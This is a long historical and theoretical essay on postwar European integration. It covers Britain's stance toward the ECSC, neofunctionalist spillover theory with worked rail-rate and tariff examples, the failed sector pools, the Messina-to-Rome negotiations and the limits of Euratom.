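In 1961 the Conservative prime minister Harold Macmillan applied to join the EEC. De Gaulle vetoed the application in January 1963. He argued that Britain was an island whose trade tied it to distant countries, a view close to the one British ministers had expressed in 1950. Harold Wilson's Labour government applied again in 1967, but de Gaulle blocked the application that November, before negotiations began. He resigned in 1969, and his successor, Georges Pompidou, let the talks go ahead. Britain entered the EEC, the ECSC and Euratom on 1 January 1973, along with Denmark and Ireland.

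### Was the refusal a mistake?

The case that Britain misjudged its interest rests mainly on what happened later, when it asked to join a more ambitious organisation whose tariff and farm policy others had designed. Britain might also have shaped the ECSC from inside. The Dutch got a Council of Ministers out of the Paris talks, and Britain, with half the coal, could surely have got more. In 1950 officials had told the Cabinet that refusing would probably not prevent Britain from taking part in some way later. They were right about association, but Britain was shut out of membership for ten years after 1963.

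In the Cabinet's defence, it had only a principle to judge, and even Monnet's team had not worked out the details. Staying out of the ECSC also seems to have done Britain little economic harm, since the Community changed so little in its early years. In 1955 the Labour spokesman Alfred Robens told the Commons that history had already proved his party right. It is far from certain that France would have accepted Britain on the terms it gave the Dutch, or that the High Authority would have been as independent with Britain taking part.

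The Cabinet's choice in June 1950 was reasonable given what it knew. Britain's decision to leave the common market talks in 1955 is harder to defend. By then it had watched the High Authority for three years and seen how cautious it was, so it could no longer say it lacked details about how such a body would behave. It also had less excuse for assuming that the six would fail without it.

Monnet had expected Britain to change its mind. "When they see us succeed they will join us," he told an American historian in September 1956, as the historian recalled in the magazine VQR. He was right, but it was the EEC's success that drew Britain in. Monnet had played only a limited part in negotiating the EEC treaty because he was more interested in Euratom.

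## How is authority over one sector supposed to spread to others?

Monnet's group expected merging coal and steel to lead to further steps but had not worked out how. Political scientists later tried to explain this with neofunctionalism, the theory that common authority over one part of the economy creates pressure for common authority over others. Neofunctionalists call this process spillover.

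### Mitrany and Monnet

The theory grew out of an older doctrine, functionalism, which the scholar David Mitrany set out in *A Working Peace System* (1943). According to the political scientist P. G. Bock's summary in *International Integration*, an encyclopedia article by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues, functionalists thought that wars grew out of poverty and social breakdown, which national governments could not cure because these problems crossed borders. They wanted to hand technical jobs, one at a time, to international agencies designed for each job, like the Universal Postal Union, which had coordinated mail between countries since the nineteenth century. They expected governments to copy the agencies that worked, and agencies with overlapping jobs to start coordinating. A general political authority would eventually emerge, but Mitrany was vague about that stage.

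Inis Claude, the critic Bock takes most seriously, doubted that anyone could separate economic work from politics. He also pointed out that functional agencies were supposed to produce a long peace but needed one in order to grow.

Like Mitrany, Monnet favoured experts and practical tasks. But he chose coal and steel because they were politically explosive, confined the scheme to a few neighbouring countries, and wanted it to lead to a federation. Mitrany thought each agency's membership should depend on its task, so he saw no particular need for a regional bloc.

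### What Haas and Lindberg proposed

*The Uniting of Europe* (Haas, 1958) turned Monnet's hunch into a theory. It defined political integration as a process in which political actors in several countries "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre" with authority over the existing states. This process would end in a new political community on top of the old ones. Leon Lindberg, who published a study of the early EEC in 1963, defined integration more cautiously, leaving out loyalties and naming no end point (Niemann and Schmitter, *Neofunctionalism*, 2009).

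The actors in both books are mostly party leaders, businessmen, union officials and civil servants. Public opinion hardly matters, as long as voters don't object. Haas thought authority could spread without anyone wanting a united Europe, if each group tried to get the most out of the common institutions for its own reasons.

Haas used "loyalties" to mean a group's view of where its interests were best served, rather than patriotic feeling, as Rosamond (2005) explains in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*. A miners' union, for example, shifts its loyalty when it stops asking Bonn for better housing and starts asking Luxembourg. The trouble with this definition is that the union could shift back just as easily if Bonn made a better offer.

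Accounts differ on what starts the pressure to extend authority. According to Alter and Steinberg, Haas expected it to start with success. Firms and workers who gained from the ECSC would support it, and other industries would ask for the same. In his own part of *International Integration*, written ten years after the book, Haas emphasized disappointment. When the common body performs badly, the people who rely on it blame its lack of powers and ask governments to give it more.

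Both could happen, but together they make the theory hard to refute, because it would be supported whether the ECSC succeeded or failed. The evidence against it would be people deciding that the original aim was the mistake. By 1968 Haas allowed for this and wrote that there was "nothing inevitable" about spillover. According to Niemann and Schmitter, in 1958 he had thought the process was automatic and had expected a European political community before the EEC's twelve-year transition period ended.

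Haas used one word for several different mechanisms. Later writers separated them into functional, political and cultivated spillover.

### Functional spillover: the price of a train journey

Functional spillover comes from economic links between sectors. A common policy for one sector doesn't work properly because a linked sector is still under national control, so the officials running the policy, or the firms subject to it, ask for common control there too. Showing that this happened requires evidence that a common policy was failing for that reason and that governments extended common authority because of the failure. A link between two sectors isn't enough evidence, since most sectors are linked.

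Rail freight is the standard example. The Treaty of Paris required a mine to charge comparable buyers the same price. But coal and steel are heavy, and for some buyers transport made up as much as half of the delivered price. The French transport ministry's *La politique des transports de la Communauté européenne* (1963) illustrates the problem with the line from Pont-à-Mousson, in Lorraine, to Essen, in the Ruhr. Each railway charged a fixed fee per load, called a terminal charge, plus a rate per kilometre that fell with distance. At the frontier, the German railway added a second terminal charge and started counting kilometres from zero again. The ministry compared the effect to a customs duty.

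Suppose a mine sells coal at 60 francs a tonne to two steelworks, each 400 kilometres away. One is in the same country as the mine, and the other is across a border halfway along the line. Each country's railway charges a terminal fee of 10 francs, then 20 francs for the first 200 kilometres and 10 for the next 200.

| Steelworks | Terminal charges | Distance charges | Delivered price |
|---|---|---|---|
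| At home | 10 | 20 + 10 | 100 |
| Abroad, under the old system | 10 + 10 | 20 + 20 | 120 |
| Abroad, under the 1955 agreement | 10 (half of 10 + 10) | 20 + 10 | 100 |

The mine has obeyed the treaty, yet the foreign steelworks pays a fifth more.

The High Authority's transport experts first considered a single scale of charges for all domestic and international coal and steel traffic. They gave it up partly because Article 70 of the treaty left transport policy to governments. Coal and steel also brought in a large part of the railways' income, and a special scale would have put coal and steel rates out of line with those for every other product. On 21 March 1955 the governments agreed to a more limited change. The railways would phase out the second terminal charge, and the per-kilometre rate would fall with the length of the whole journey, although each country kept its own scale for its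 own stretch. Cross-border traffic then grew so much that the railways' revenue rose, although some people had feared they would lose money.

This hardly counts as spillover, because the treaty had already told the High Authority to deal with international rail rates. The real pressure to go further came afterwards, when railways offered hundreds of reduced rates to win traffic back from barges and lorries. The High Authority had to decide which of these rates were fair competition, but it could hardly tell, because barge and road operators didn't publish their prices. Its work on coal prices had therefore led it to lorry rates. It issued a decision on road transport in 1959, but after a Court ruling in 1960 it fell back on a recommendation that prices be made public.

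Members of the ECSC's own Assembly expected this spread. In *La coordination des transports européens*, a report for the Assembly's transport committee, Kapteyn (1957) recalled the committee's earlier finding that the treaty had an "internal dynamism" that forced governments to take common measures outside its limits. Changing the rates for carrying coal and steel had affected the transport of other goods. The committee asked a former head of the Dutch transport ministry, the head of a German shipping firm and a director of the French railways whether governments could coordinate rail, road and water transport for coal and steel alone. All three answered that it was neither desirable nor easy. Their agreement is better evidence than the committee's own finding, because they came from rival branches of transport, while committee members could be expected to favour wider common powers.

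Taxes raised the same difficulty. French steel sold in Germany was taxed at the lower German turnover rate instead of the high French one, while German steel sold in France was taxed at the French rate. German producers thought this was unfair. In 1953 a committee under the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen advised the High Authority to leave the system alone, because changing the rule only for coal and steel would create new distortions.

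The High Authority had even less control over exchange rates. If the franc loses a tenth of its value against the mark, French steel becomes a tenth cheaper in Germany and Ruhr coal becomes about 11 per cent more expensive in France, even though no firm has changed its prices. To prevent this, the High Authority would have needed a say over monetary policy.

The functional argument is useful for identifying the next problem, but much less useful for predicting what governments will do about it, since they can also tolerate the distortion, patch it, or exempt the sector. They patched the rail rates. Their 1955 agreement was later extended to traffic through Switzerland and Austria, but it still covered only coal and steel when they ended it in 2001 through the Council of the European Union's *Decision of the Representatives of the Governments of the Member States*.

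### Political spillover: parties, unions and employers

Political spillover happens when people change where they take their demands. Employers, unions and parties find that the common institutions now make decisions that affect them. They set up offices and alliances at that level, begin to see advantages in common policies, and press their governments for more of them. Lindberg extended the argument to national civil servants, who met one another and the common executive's staff so often in committees that they might start looking for shared solutions. Later writers called this *engrenage*, the French word for the meshing of gears. Evidence of political spillover would be a group that changed its demands because it had dealt with the common institutions.

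Haas compared the parties, trade associations and unions of the six countries in 1952 and 1957, then examined the cross-border associations they had formed. He later wrote that industrialists, dealers and unions in coal and steel wanted related industries brought under common rules, and that they formed new associations across frontiers while their ties with old allies at home weakened. Socialists hoped for welfare measures they could not get through their national parliaments, liberals hoped for freer trade, and both thought they would gain. Haas concluded in 1958 that "political integration is taking place".

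The most striking case is the German Social Democrats, who voted against the Treaty of Paris in January 1952 and for the EEC and Euratom treaties in July 1957. Five years of dealing with the High Authority may well have helped change their minds, since the French takeover of the Ruhr that they had feared had not happened. But other things had changed too. Kurt Schumacher, the party leader who had fought the Schuman Plan, died in 1952. The Saar, a coal district that France had controlled economically since the war, joined West Germany at the start of 1957, which removed one of the party's main grievances. The West German economy was also booming.

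The unions are weaker evidence than they look, because they backed the ECSC before it existed. According to *The High Authority of the ECSC, the European Network of Trade Unions and the DGB* (2009), the unions of the six countries agreed to support the Schuman Plan and tried to take part directly in the Paris negotiations. The DGB, the German union federation, regularly got its people into government delegations. Belonging to the ECSC therefore can't have won the unions over, although it may have strengthened their support.

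The test is weak mainly because Haas compared the same groups at two dates and did not also look at a group that the ECSC had left alone. It would be much easier to credit the ECSC with the change if he had shown that coal and steel firms warmed to common institutions sooner than textile or chemical firms in the same countries. Alter and Steinberg, who follow the ECSC to its end in 2002, conclude that it never shifted loyalties.

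*From National Corporatism to Transnational Pluralism* explains that neofunctionalists expected cross-border interest groups to substitute for popular attachment to the new community, which is why Haas cared so much about associations. If the groups came to Luxembourg only to lobby and then went home, there was little else to hold the community together.

### Cultivated spillover: the officials

Cultivated spillover happens when the common institutions' own staff work to extend their institution's authority because they want it to grow. They are at the center of every negotiation, so they can suggest deals, recruit allies in national ministries and trade associations, and point out problems that only more common authority would solve. Lindberg expected the Commission to co-opt national elites informally in this way.

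Haas described three ways negotiators can settle a dispute. Suppose Belgium wants common money for its loss-making mines, the Netherlands wants lower freight rates, and each dislikes the other's idea. If governments settle on the lowest common denominator, they do only what the more reluctant side accepts, which may be nothing. If they split the difference, Belgium gets half the money and the Netherlands half the cut. In the third case, a mediator such as the High Authority combines the two demands, so both governments get most of what they asked for and the High Authority gets a fund to manage and freight rates to supervise. Haas called this upgrading the common interest, and he thought it set supranational bodies apart.

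Officials deserve credit for a deal only if the governments would not have reached it without them. That is hard to establish, because officials who propose what governments already want look just as influential as officials who persuade them. For example, the Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution from Kapteyn's committee asking for independent experts to study general transport coordination. The resolution reached the governments' committee in Brussels that was preparing the EEC treaty. The treaty did provide for a common transport policy, but this doesn't prove the resolution had any effect.

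The High Authority was more cautious about cartels and price lists than one would expect of an institution intent on gaining power. Haas seems to have had doubts too, since he put a question mark in the title of his chapter on it, "Independent Federal Executive?"

### Where it should work

Haas argued in *International Integration* that spillover required a starting task that was specific and economically important. He thought standardising railway wagons or road signs would be too trivial to lead to further integration. Defence was less promising than a common market, and cultural programmes had achieved little.

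Spillover also needed pluralist societies, where parties, firms and unions organise freely and compete for influence, because most of the pressure for integration comes from these groups. The elites in each country had to be similar, open to new people, not too attached to an ideology, and able to expect compatible gains from cooperation. Countries of very different power and wealth would struggle to integrate. In 1964 Haas and Philippe Schmitter added the level of existing trade and other dealings between the countries. Niemann and Schmitter also mention continued economic growth in Europe, a condition that Haas never stated but seems to have assumed.

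The theory was developed from the Community's six founding members, which met these conditions unusually well and so were also its easiest test. Haas and his colleagues soon tried applying it to other continents and had to revise it.

### The rival theory

In the 1990s the American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik developed the main alternative, liberal intergovernmentalism, which explains integration in three stages. First, each government works out what it wants, mainly from the interests of its own producers. Exporters want open markets, and firms that can't compete want protection. Then the governments bargain, and the one that needs a deal least gets the best terms because it can most easily walk away. Finally, they decide how much authority to hand over, which is more when they don't trust one another to keep the bargain. For example, a French government that doubted the West German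 government would ever break up the Ruhr's coal sales agency had good reason to want an outside body with the power to do it.

The theory allows for strong common institutions. Officials and judges may well rule against a government, but the governments expected that when they signed the treaty, and they set the limits on the institutions' powers. The theory is also consistent with a series of treaties, because governments can make a second deal for new reasons of their own.

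Haas thought that the two theories were closer than Moravcsik made out. Rosamond quotes his remark, in 2001, that the core assumptions of liberal intergovernmentalism were "identical" with those of neofunctionalism. Both do start from groups and governments pursuing their interests. But they lead to different expectations on at least three points:

1. **A common policy that fails because a neighbouring sector is under national control.** Neofunctionalists expect growing demands to bring that sector under common authority. Liberal intergovernmentalists expect this only if important producers in the leading countries would gain, and otherwise expect governments to live with the failure or deal with it at home.
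2. **The timing of changes of mind.** If neofunctionalists are right, parties and trade associations change their demands after working with the common institutions, and those with the most contact change first. If liberal intergovernmentalists are right, demands follow exports, prices and competitiveness, and would have changed in much the same way without the institutions.
3. **The influence of common officials.** Neofunctionalists expect officials to steer governments into agreements that none of them had planned, and to gain powers that governments find hard to take back. Liberal intergovernmentalists expect agreements to stay within what the governments wanted, with terms that reflect their bargaining strength, and expect governments to keep a veto where their main interests are at stake.

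## Why did later single-sector plans fail, and how did governments turn to a general common market?

Between 1950 and 1952 French politicians proposed four more communities on the coal and steel model, for farming, transport, defence and health, but all four failed. In 1957 the six governments instead founded a general common market and gave its executive less independent power than the High Authority had.

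### Farming, transport and health

Pierre Pflimlin, who was about to return to the French agriculture ministry, proposed a "green pool" in June 1950, a month after Schuman's declaration. It would be a common market in farm goods under a High Authority for agriculture. According to CVCE's *The green pool*, France had surpluses of wheat, butter, wine and sugar, and needed secure buyers before American aid ran out. Sicco Mansholt, the Dutch agriculture minister, supported the idea but wanted it to cover all farm products and every OEEC country. His government did not back him.

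France took the plan to the Council of Europe, a forum of Western European governments and parliamentarians that included Britain. Britain rejected anything supranational, and the Scandinavian countries followed. Farmers' unions defended national protection, and several governments doubted that their farms could compete. When France dropped the High Authority from the plan, the others still refused, so sovereignty can't have been the only obstacle. In July 1954 the governments handed the matter to the OEEC, which set up an ordinary committee of ministers in January 1955.

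Édouard Bonnefous, a French member of parliament, also used the Council of Europe's Assembly to propose a transport authority, on 16 August 1950. It would have run for 25 years and covered road, rail, air and ports. CVCE's *The transport pool* reports that governments objected to the power they would have to give up, since transport affected the whole economy. The Penguin Companion to European Union's *European Conference of Ministers of Transport (ECMT)* singles out West German resistance. In October 1953 Britain and 14 other countries instead signed a protocol creating a conference of transport ministers (Hansard (1953)), which CVCE dismisses as a debating club.

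Transport should have been the easiest case for neofunctionalists, because freight charges made up so much of the price of coal. But governments had mostly settled the transport question before the common market in coal was a year old, so the pressure from rail rates had little time to build.

Paul Ribeyre, the French health minister, proposed the health or "white" pool in his *Statement by Paul Ribeyre on the establishment of a European Health Community* (1952). It would be a common market in medicines and medical equipment, with a High Authority that would tax their sale. He expected opposition and promised to involve the affected industries in writing the treaty.

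The plan still met opposition, mainly from the drug laboratories and the cotton industry, which also supplied hospitals, according to CVCE's *The white pool*. A conference in Paris on 12 and 13 December 1952 agreed only to set up an expert committee, and *Der Weiße Pool*, a thesis based on French archives, found that the committee never met. Later attempts in the Council of Europe failed, and politicians had stopped discussing the plan by the mid-1950s.

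### The army and the Political Community

The European Defence Community got much further. The United States wanted West Germany to rearm, and in October 1950 France responded by proposing a European army that would include German soldiers. Dwan's *An Uncommon Community* (1996) describes the proposal as modelled on the coal and steel plan. The six signed the treaty on 27 May 1952. Four of them ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Treaty establishing the European Defence Community*, and Italy was waiting for France.

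French opponents disliked both the loss of a national army and the return of German soldiers. Daladier, a prewar prime minister, called the project "perilous for France and for peace", and much of the French army was also hostile, according to ALCIDE Project's *The European Defense Community (EDC)*. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly refused to ratify the treaty. That October the governments agreed to let West Germany rearm within NATO, which gave it a national army despite some deputies' fear of German soldiers.

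The plan for a European Political Community failed along with the defence treaty. Article 38 of that treaty required the future defence assembly to draft the plan, but the six foreign ministers didn't want to wait. On 10 September 1952 they gave the job to an enlarged version of the ECSC's Assembly.

The resulting *Draft Treaty embodying the Statute of the European Community* (1953) went far beyond the ECSC. It provided for a directly elected chamber, a senate chosen by national parliaments and an executive answerable to both. This new community would have formed a single legal entity with the coal and steel and defence communities, and the whole was to be "indissoluble". The Dutch government would not accept this without firm commitments on trade, while France wanted to limit further integration to the political side of coal, steel and defence. The governments were still arguing when the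 French vote ended the project.

### Beyen's case against sectors

The Dutch demand came from Johan Willem Beyen, a former international banker who became foreign minister in 1952. The prime minister, Willem Drees, had thought him a safe choice because he showed no sign of federalist views. But at the Luxembourg meeting in September, Beyen joined the drafting committee, became its chairman as the only minister on it, and got a reference to common economic development into the resolution.

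Beyen had worked for Unilever, which David Mitrany also advised. Harryvan's *In Pursuit of Influence* (2007) explains that Beyen agreed with Mitrany about putting welfare before sovereignty, but thought that a separate agency for each sector would fragment the economy.

He explained why on 5 May 1953 in a memorandum to the other five governments, published by CVCE as *Mémorandum du gouvernement des Pays-Bas concernant la Communauté européenne* (2003). He argued that because every sector was closely tied to the others, talks about pooling just one risked producing a commercial deal that preserved an outdated pattern of production, sometimes at the expense of other industries. The six could still cooperate in particular sectors, he wrote, but they should create no High Authorities outside coal and steel.

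Beyen gave no figures, but a simple example shows how freeing trade in one sector can distort competition in another. Suppose a foreign machine costs 100 francs and contains 50 francs' worth of steel, and France charges a 20 per cent duty on both machines and steel. A French machine maker then pays 60 francs for steel and can charge 120 for the machine. That leaves 60 for wages and profit, while the foreign rival has 50. If France abolishes only the duty on steel, the French firm has 70 left, so its advantage grows from 10 francs to 20 even though France has opened its steel market.

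Beyen wanted to cut all tariffs together instead. In the *Memorandum from the Netherlands Ministry of Foreign Affairs on European integration* of 11 December 1952 (CVCE, 2003), he proposed abolishing import duties among the six within a fixed number of years and setting a common tariff on imports from other countries. Countries in trouble could use escape clauses, but only when the Community allowed it.

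This suited the Netherlands, which exported a lot and already had low tariffs. CVCE's *The Beyen Plan* traces the proposal chiefly to the Ouchy Convention of 1932, in which the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg agreed to cut duties on one another's goods by a tenth each year. In 1950, Beyen's predecessor, Dirk Stikker, had proposed that the OEEC free trade one industry after another, but the OEEC shelved his plan.

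### From Messina to the Spaak report

After the defeat of the Defence Community, the High Authority wanted to extend its authority to transport and other kinds of energy. Its vice-president, Franz Etzel, thought parliaments would accept this because coal competed with other fuels and freight costs affected coal and steel prices. According to the historian Loth in *60 Years ago*, the ECSC's Assembly voted on 2 December 1954 to add gas, electricity, nuclear energy and transport. Monnet, who had decided to leave the High Authority, cared most about nuclear energy.

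On 2 April 1955 Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, put Monnet's proposals to France, West Germany and Italy. Two days later Beyen sent Spaak a memorandum arguing that sector integration hurt consumers and the industries left out, and was more likely to create cartels than to raise productivity. Beyen wanted a customs union that would lead to full economic union.

Neither idea had enough support. French industry and unions opposed a common market. CVCE lists a French foreign ministry note from April that warned of deindustrialisation and renewed German dominance. Ludwig Erhard, the West German economics minister, wanted freer trade with the whole world and saw a customs union of six countries as an obstacle to it. West Germany had little interest in a nuclear community that would mainly help France.

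Monnet proposed combining the common market with a nuclear community. The common market would attract the Dutch and the Germans, and the nuclear community would make it easier for France to accept the common market. Uri drafted a text that put energy and transport first and general integration second. Beyen accepted the compromise but removed the reference to the ECSC. CVCE's *The Benelux Memorandum* records that the three Benelux governments sent the final version, which included both the sector plans and the common market, to the other ECSC governments in May.

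The six foreign ministers met in Messina, Sicily, from 1 to 3 June 1955. Antoine Pinay of France would not commit to a common market, and Walter Hallstein of West Germany rejected new institutions. On the second evening their officials reported no agreement. During the night the ministers passed the *Resolution adopted by the Ministers of Foreign Affairs of the Member States* (1955), which listed everyone's aims as subjects for study. It referred to creating a common market and common institutions but committed nobody to a treaty. Time magazine wrote that little was left of the dream of European unity apart from the coal and steel community.

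The governments put Spaak in charge of the study, a choice that turned out to matter more than the declaration. From November he worked mainly with the heads of delegation, and with Uri and a German official, Hans von der Groeben. His committee rejected both a free trade area and an expanded ECSC as unachievable and, to some extent, undesirable. The talks had stalled by the end of November. They progressed again only after Adenauer ordered his ministers in January 1956 not to let them fail, and Guy Mollet, a Socialist who wanted them to succeed, became French prime minister.

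The committee's report, dated 21 April 1956, followed Beyen's approach closely. An English version, the ECSC High Authority's *The Brussels Report* (1956), sets out a customs union in three stages of four years. Duties between members would normally fall by 30 per cent of their original level in the first stage, another 30 in the second and the remaining 40 in the third. A government could cut some duties more slowly if it cut others faster. A common fund would pay up to half of certain costs of retraining and moving workers, without requiring proof that they had lost their jobs because of the common market.

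The treaty for a general common market included chapters on farming and transport, the two sectors that had failed to get a High Authority. Farming would be part of the common market, with a common policy to follow. Transport would get a division within the new executive, the European Commission, but no institution of its own.

### The French and German terms

The six opened treaty talks in June 1956. France needed special treatment because its industry feared German competition and Mollet led a minority government. These were the main French demands and what became of them:

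| French demand | Objection | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the working week from 48 to 40 hours and bring social costs into line during the first stage | West Germany refused | A vague statement of intent, with possible protection for French industries if hours did not converge |
| A say over whether to enter the second stage | Partners wanted a firm timetable | Unanimity needed after four and five years, a qualified majority after six |
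| Keep export aid and import charges while France had a trade deficit | Little resistance | Allowed in principle |
| A protected European market for French farm goods | German farmers feared competition, and the Dutch thought the subsidies too high | A common farm policy, with details left until after the treaty took effect |
| Open the market to overseas territories and help pay for their development | West Germany did not want to pay | A fund of $581 million for five years, less than half of what France first wanted |

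The common market gave West German industry a large market for its exports and Adenauer another tie to the West. His government refused to sign a nuclear treaty without it, since he feared that France would accept the nuclear treaty and reject the common market. In France, Mollet's government emphasised the nuclear plan. His foreign minister, Christian Pineau, later said, "Euratom was the smokescreen behind which the Common Market had hidden itself."

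In October 1956 the talks broke down over working hours, and Erhard wanted to abandon them for Britain's free trade area. Adenauer met Mollet in Paris on 6 November, at the height of the Suez crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union forced Britain and France to end their attack on Egypt. During the meeting, Mollet learned by telephone that Britain had accepted a ceasefire. "And now we must create Europe!" Adenauer told him. They accepted their experts' compromise without further discussion.

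Loth thinks Suez made the French much more aware that they needed a united Europe. But Adenauer had already decided to rescue the talks, and France and West Germany had settled the future of the Saar in October. The French National Assembly approved the treaties in July 1957 by 342 votes to 239, and they took effect on 1 January 1958.

The broad agenda helped because governments could trade losses in one sector for gains in another. A farm pool offered West German farmers little except French competition. In a general market, West Germany could accept more French food in return for selling more machinery. Such bargaining was probably a bigger advantage than the economic efficiency that Beyen emphasised.

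### A wider scope and a weaker executive

The EEC had a far wider remit than the ECSC. Article 3 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* (1957, Wikisource) covers trade in all goods, the movement of workers and capital, farming, transport, competition, and a common commercial policy towards the rest of the world.

The Commission could do much less on its own than the High Authority. In most areas the Commission could only propose laws for the Council of Ministers to adopt, whereas the High Authority could act on prices and cartels without the ministers' consent. At first the Council needed unanimity for most important decisions. It also controlled the Commission's budget, while the High Authority was funded by its own levy.

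The Commission did have some powers of its own. Under Article 13 it set the timetable for ending charges that worked like customs duties, and the Spaak report had proposed letting it rule on national subsidies. In many cases the Council could not vote by majority without a Commission proposal. This protected small countries from a deal among the large ones and gave the Commission some control over the Council's agenda across the whole economy. The High Authority had greater powers, but it used them so cautiously that the two bodies differed less in practice than the treaties suggest.

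The change came partly from French wariness of supranational bodies after the defence vote, and partly from the breadth of the EEC treaty. The ECSC treaty covered only two industries, so governments could write detailed rules and leave an independent body to apply them. They could not do that for farming, transport and trade together, so much of the EEC treaty only set aims and left the laws to be made later. Ministers wanted to make those laws themselves. Mansholt and the Dutch wanted a stronger Commission, and Italy and West Germany wanted a stronger parliament, but in January 1957 the six settled on the Council as the lawmaker.

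### Did Messina confirm spillover?

A neofunctionalist can make a good case that the common market grew out of the ECSC. The same six countries belonged to both. The High Authority and its Assembly had asked for more powers before any government acted, and Monnet and Uri supplied the compromise behind the Benelux memorandum. Spaak gave the High Authority a permanent advisory place on his steering committee but brought in other European organisations only when he needed them. Some of the delegates already knew him from coal and steel. Albert Coppé, a member of the High Authority, later called the ECSC "the pilot plant of European unity" and said that the six had accepted the defects of partial integration for that reason. Beyen's argument that no sector stands alone is also the starting point of functional spillover.

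The case against spillover is stronger on how integration spread. Beyen proposed his customs union in December 1952, two months before the common market in coal opened, so he cannot have been reacting to its failures. His 1953 memorandum argued against sector integration by citing studies and talks about other sectors, which had led to nothing. He wanted no more High Authorities, and the Spaak committee rejected a larger ECSC. Of the extensions the Assembly had voted for, only nuclear energy got its own community. Governments moved transport into a general treaty under a weaker executive. The green pool and the transport pool don't count as spillover either, since Pflimlin and Bonnefous proposed them before the ECSC existed.

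So Messina is poor evidence that problems in coal and steel forced governments to integrate neighbouring sectors. It is better evidence for the influence of officials, because Monnet and Uri put together a package when neither half had enough support alone. The package still needed Adenauer and Mollet, who had political reasons of their own, to get it adopted.

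## Why did Euratom stay small?

Atomic energy was the only sector besides coal and steel to get a community of its own. Euratom began work in January 1958 with its own executive, a Commission of five. Atomic energy was a harder case than coal because the nuclear industry barely existed, governments expected it to decide their economic future, and the plants that supply fuel for electricity can also supply material for bombs. In 1957 three experts proposed that the six member states should have 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by 1967. In 1968 they had 2.2 million. By then Euratom no longer had a separate Commission.

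### Why expectations were so high

When the six signed the two Rome treaties, the greatest hopes were for Euratom. Guzzetti (1995) writes in *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* that the common market seemed more awkward to arrange and less important. According to Skogmar (1999) in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, Monnet thought governments would accept an atomic community because atomic energy held so much promise and nobody yet had vested interests in it. After his struggle with the Ruhr's coal sellers, he must have found an industry without cartels attractive. The American government also pushed harder for Euratom than for the common market, which it thought less likely to succeed.

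The Suez crisis added a fear of running short of oil. In November 1956 the six foreign ministers asked Armand, Etzel and Giordani, a Frenchman, a German and an Italian, how much nuclear power the six countries could produce. Their report, *A Target for Euratom* (1957), found that the six already imported nearly a quarter of their energy, mostly as Middle Eastern oil, and that these imports would double in ten years and triple in twenty. Reactors with a capacity of 15 million kilowatts would hold imports at their expected 1963 level. The six governments' own plans came to about 6 million.

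The three experts checked that industry could build so much by scaling up a British forecast. British firms expected to be able to supply 10 to 12 million kilowatts within ten years, about half for export. The engineering industries of the six were 1.6 times as large, which would give 16 to 19 million. But the British figure was itself a forecast, and outside France the six had almost no nuclear experience. Armand, who became Euratom's first president, admitted about a year later that they would probably miss the target.

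### What Euratom could do

Euratom's treaty is still in force. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Commission runs a common research programme and a Joint Research Centre. It can also ask governments and firms for their research plans and issue opinions that discourage duplication. The treaty therefore does provide for coordinating research, contrary to CVCE's *The causes of the failure*. But the opinions are not binding, and each common programme lasts at most five years and needs unanimous approval from the Council of Ministers.

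The powers over nuclear fuel were more ambitious. A German electricity company that wanted enriched uranium from the United States had to tell Euratom's Supply Agency how much it needed, when and at what price, and the Agency would sign the contract. Once the uranium reached Germany, it belonged to the Community, and so did any plutonium that the reactor made from it. Mines and fuel plants inside the six countries had to offer their output to the Agency first, under the treaty's "right of option".

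Both powers had large exceptions. If the Agency could not deliver in reasonable time, or could do so only at very high prices, the Commission had to let users buy abroad directly for a year at a time. The company in the example also had an unlimited right to use the uranium that the Community owned, so the Community's ownership was close to a bare legal title. Skogmar traces this right to Adenauer, who insisted on it before he would accept common ownership.

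Inspection was Euratom's strongest power. Firms had to describe their plants to the Commission and keep records of all nuclear material. Inspectors could see any place, document or person they needed to, at any time. If a firm turned them away, the president of the Court of Justice had to decide within three days whether to order the inspection. The Commission could punish a firm by withdrawing its nuclear material or putting the firm under outside management for up to four months. But inspectors had no authority over material "intended to meet defence requirements" once it was being specially processed for that purpose.

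The Commission could not order anyone to build a reactor or forbid anyone from building one. Firms had to report their larger projects to the Commission three months before signing contracts, but it could only discuss the projects with them and give its views to the government concerned.

### The French bomb and Étienne Hirsch

West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. France had made no such promise and would not give up the option. Before Euratom opened, it lost its largest industrial project, a shared uranium enrichment plant, because of this inequality. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, slightly for most power stations and greatly for bombs. France wanted the six to pay for the plant together, but the German government was unwilling to pay while France kept the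 right to make weapons. In November 1956 the United States also published low prices for enriched uranium, which made a European plant look like a waste of money. France built its own at Pierrelatte, almost entirely for military use.

France then resisted inspections. It held that the defence exemption covered every stage of production if the aim was a weapon, while the Commission thought it covered only the last stage. In 1961 France refused to let inspectors into Pierrelatte or the plutonium plant at Marcoule (Ozga, 2001, *The Principles of Nuclear Control*).

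That year Étienne Hirsch, a disciple of Monnet who had succeeded Armand as president, discussed inspections with de Gaulle. In Hirsch's account, which Guzzetti reprints, de Gaulle told him that France would give information about its defence to nobody, "and especially not to EURATOM". Hirsch replied that the treaty expressly entitled the Commission to ask. After the meeting, de Gaulle found out when Hirsch's term ended and dictated a note that France should not renew it. Pierre Châtenet, a Gaullist, took over in January 1962. CVCE gives a different reason for the decision, that Hirsch had personally approached the Americans, but it also says that de Gaulle objected to Euratom's supranational powers.

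De Gaulle broke no rule by replacing Hirsch, since the governments chose the commissioners. The replacement showed later commissioners the risk of opposing a large member state, but it probably did not decide Euratom's future. A proposal that Euratom concentrate on research instead of power stations dates from 1961, when Hirsch was still president, and was made mostly for economic reasons.

### Reactors, fuel and oil

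Two types of reactor competed in Western Europe. American designs used slightly enriched uranium and ordinary water, while the French and British ones used natural uranium, graphite and gas. The French design needed no American fuel and produced plutonium, which suited France because it wanted to be independent and was building a bomb. The other five Euratom members had no bomb programme and preferred the cheaper American reactors.

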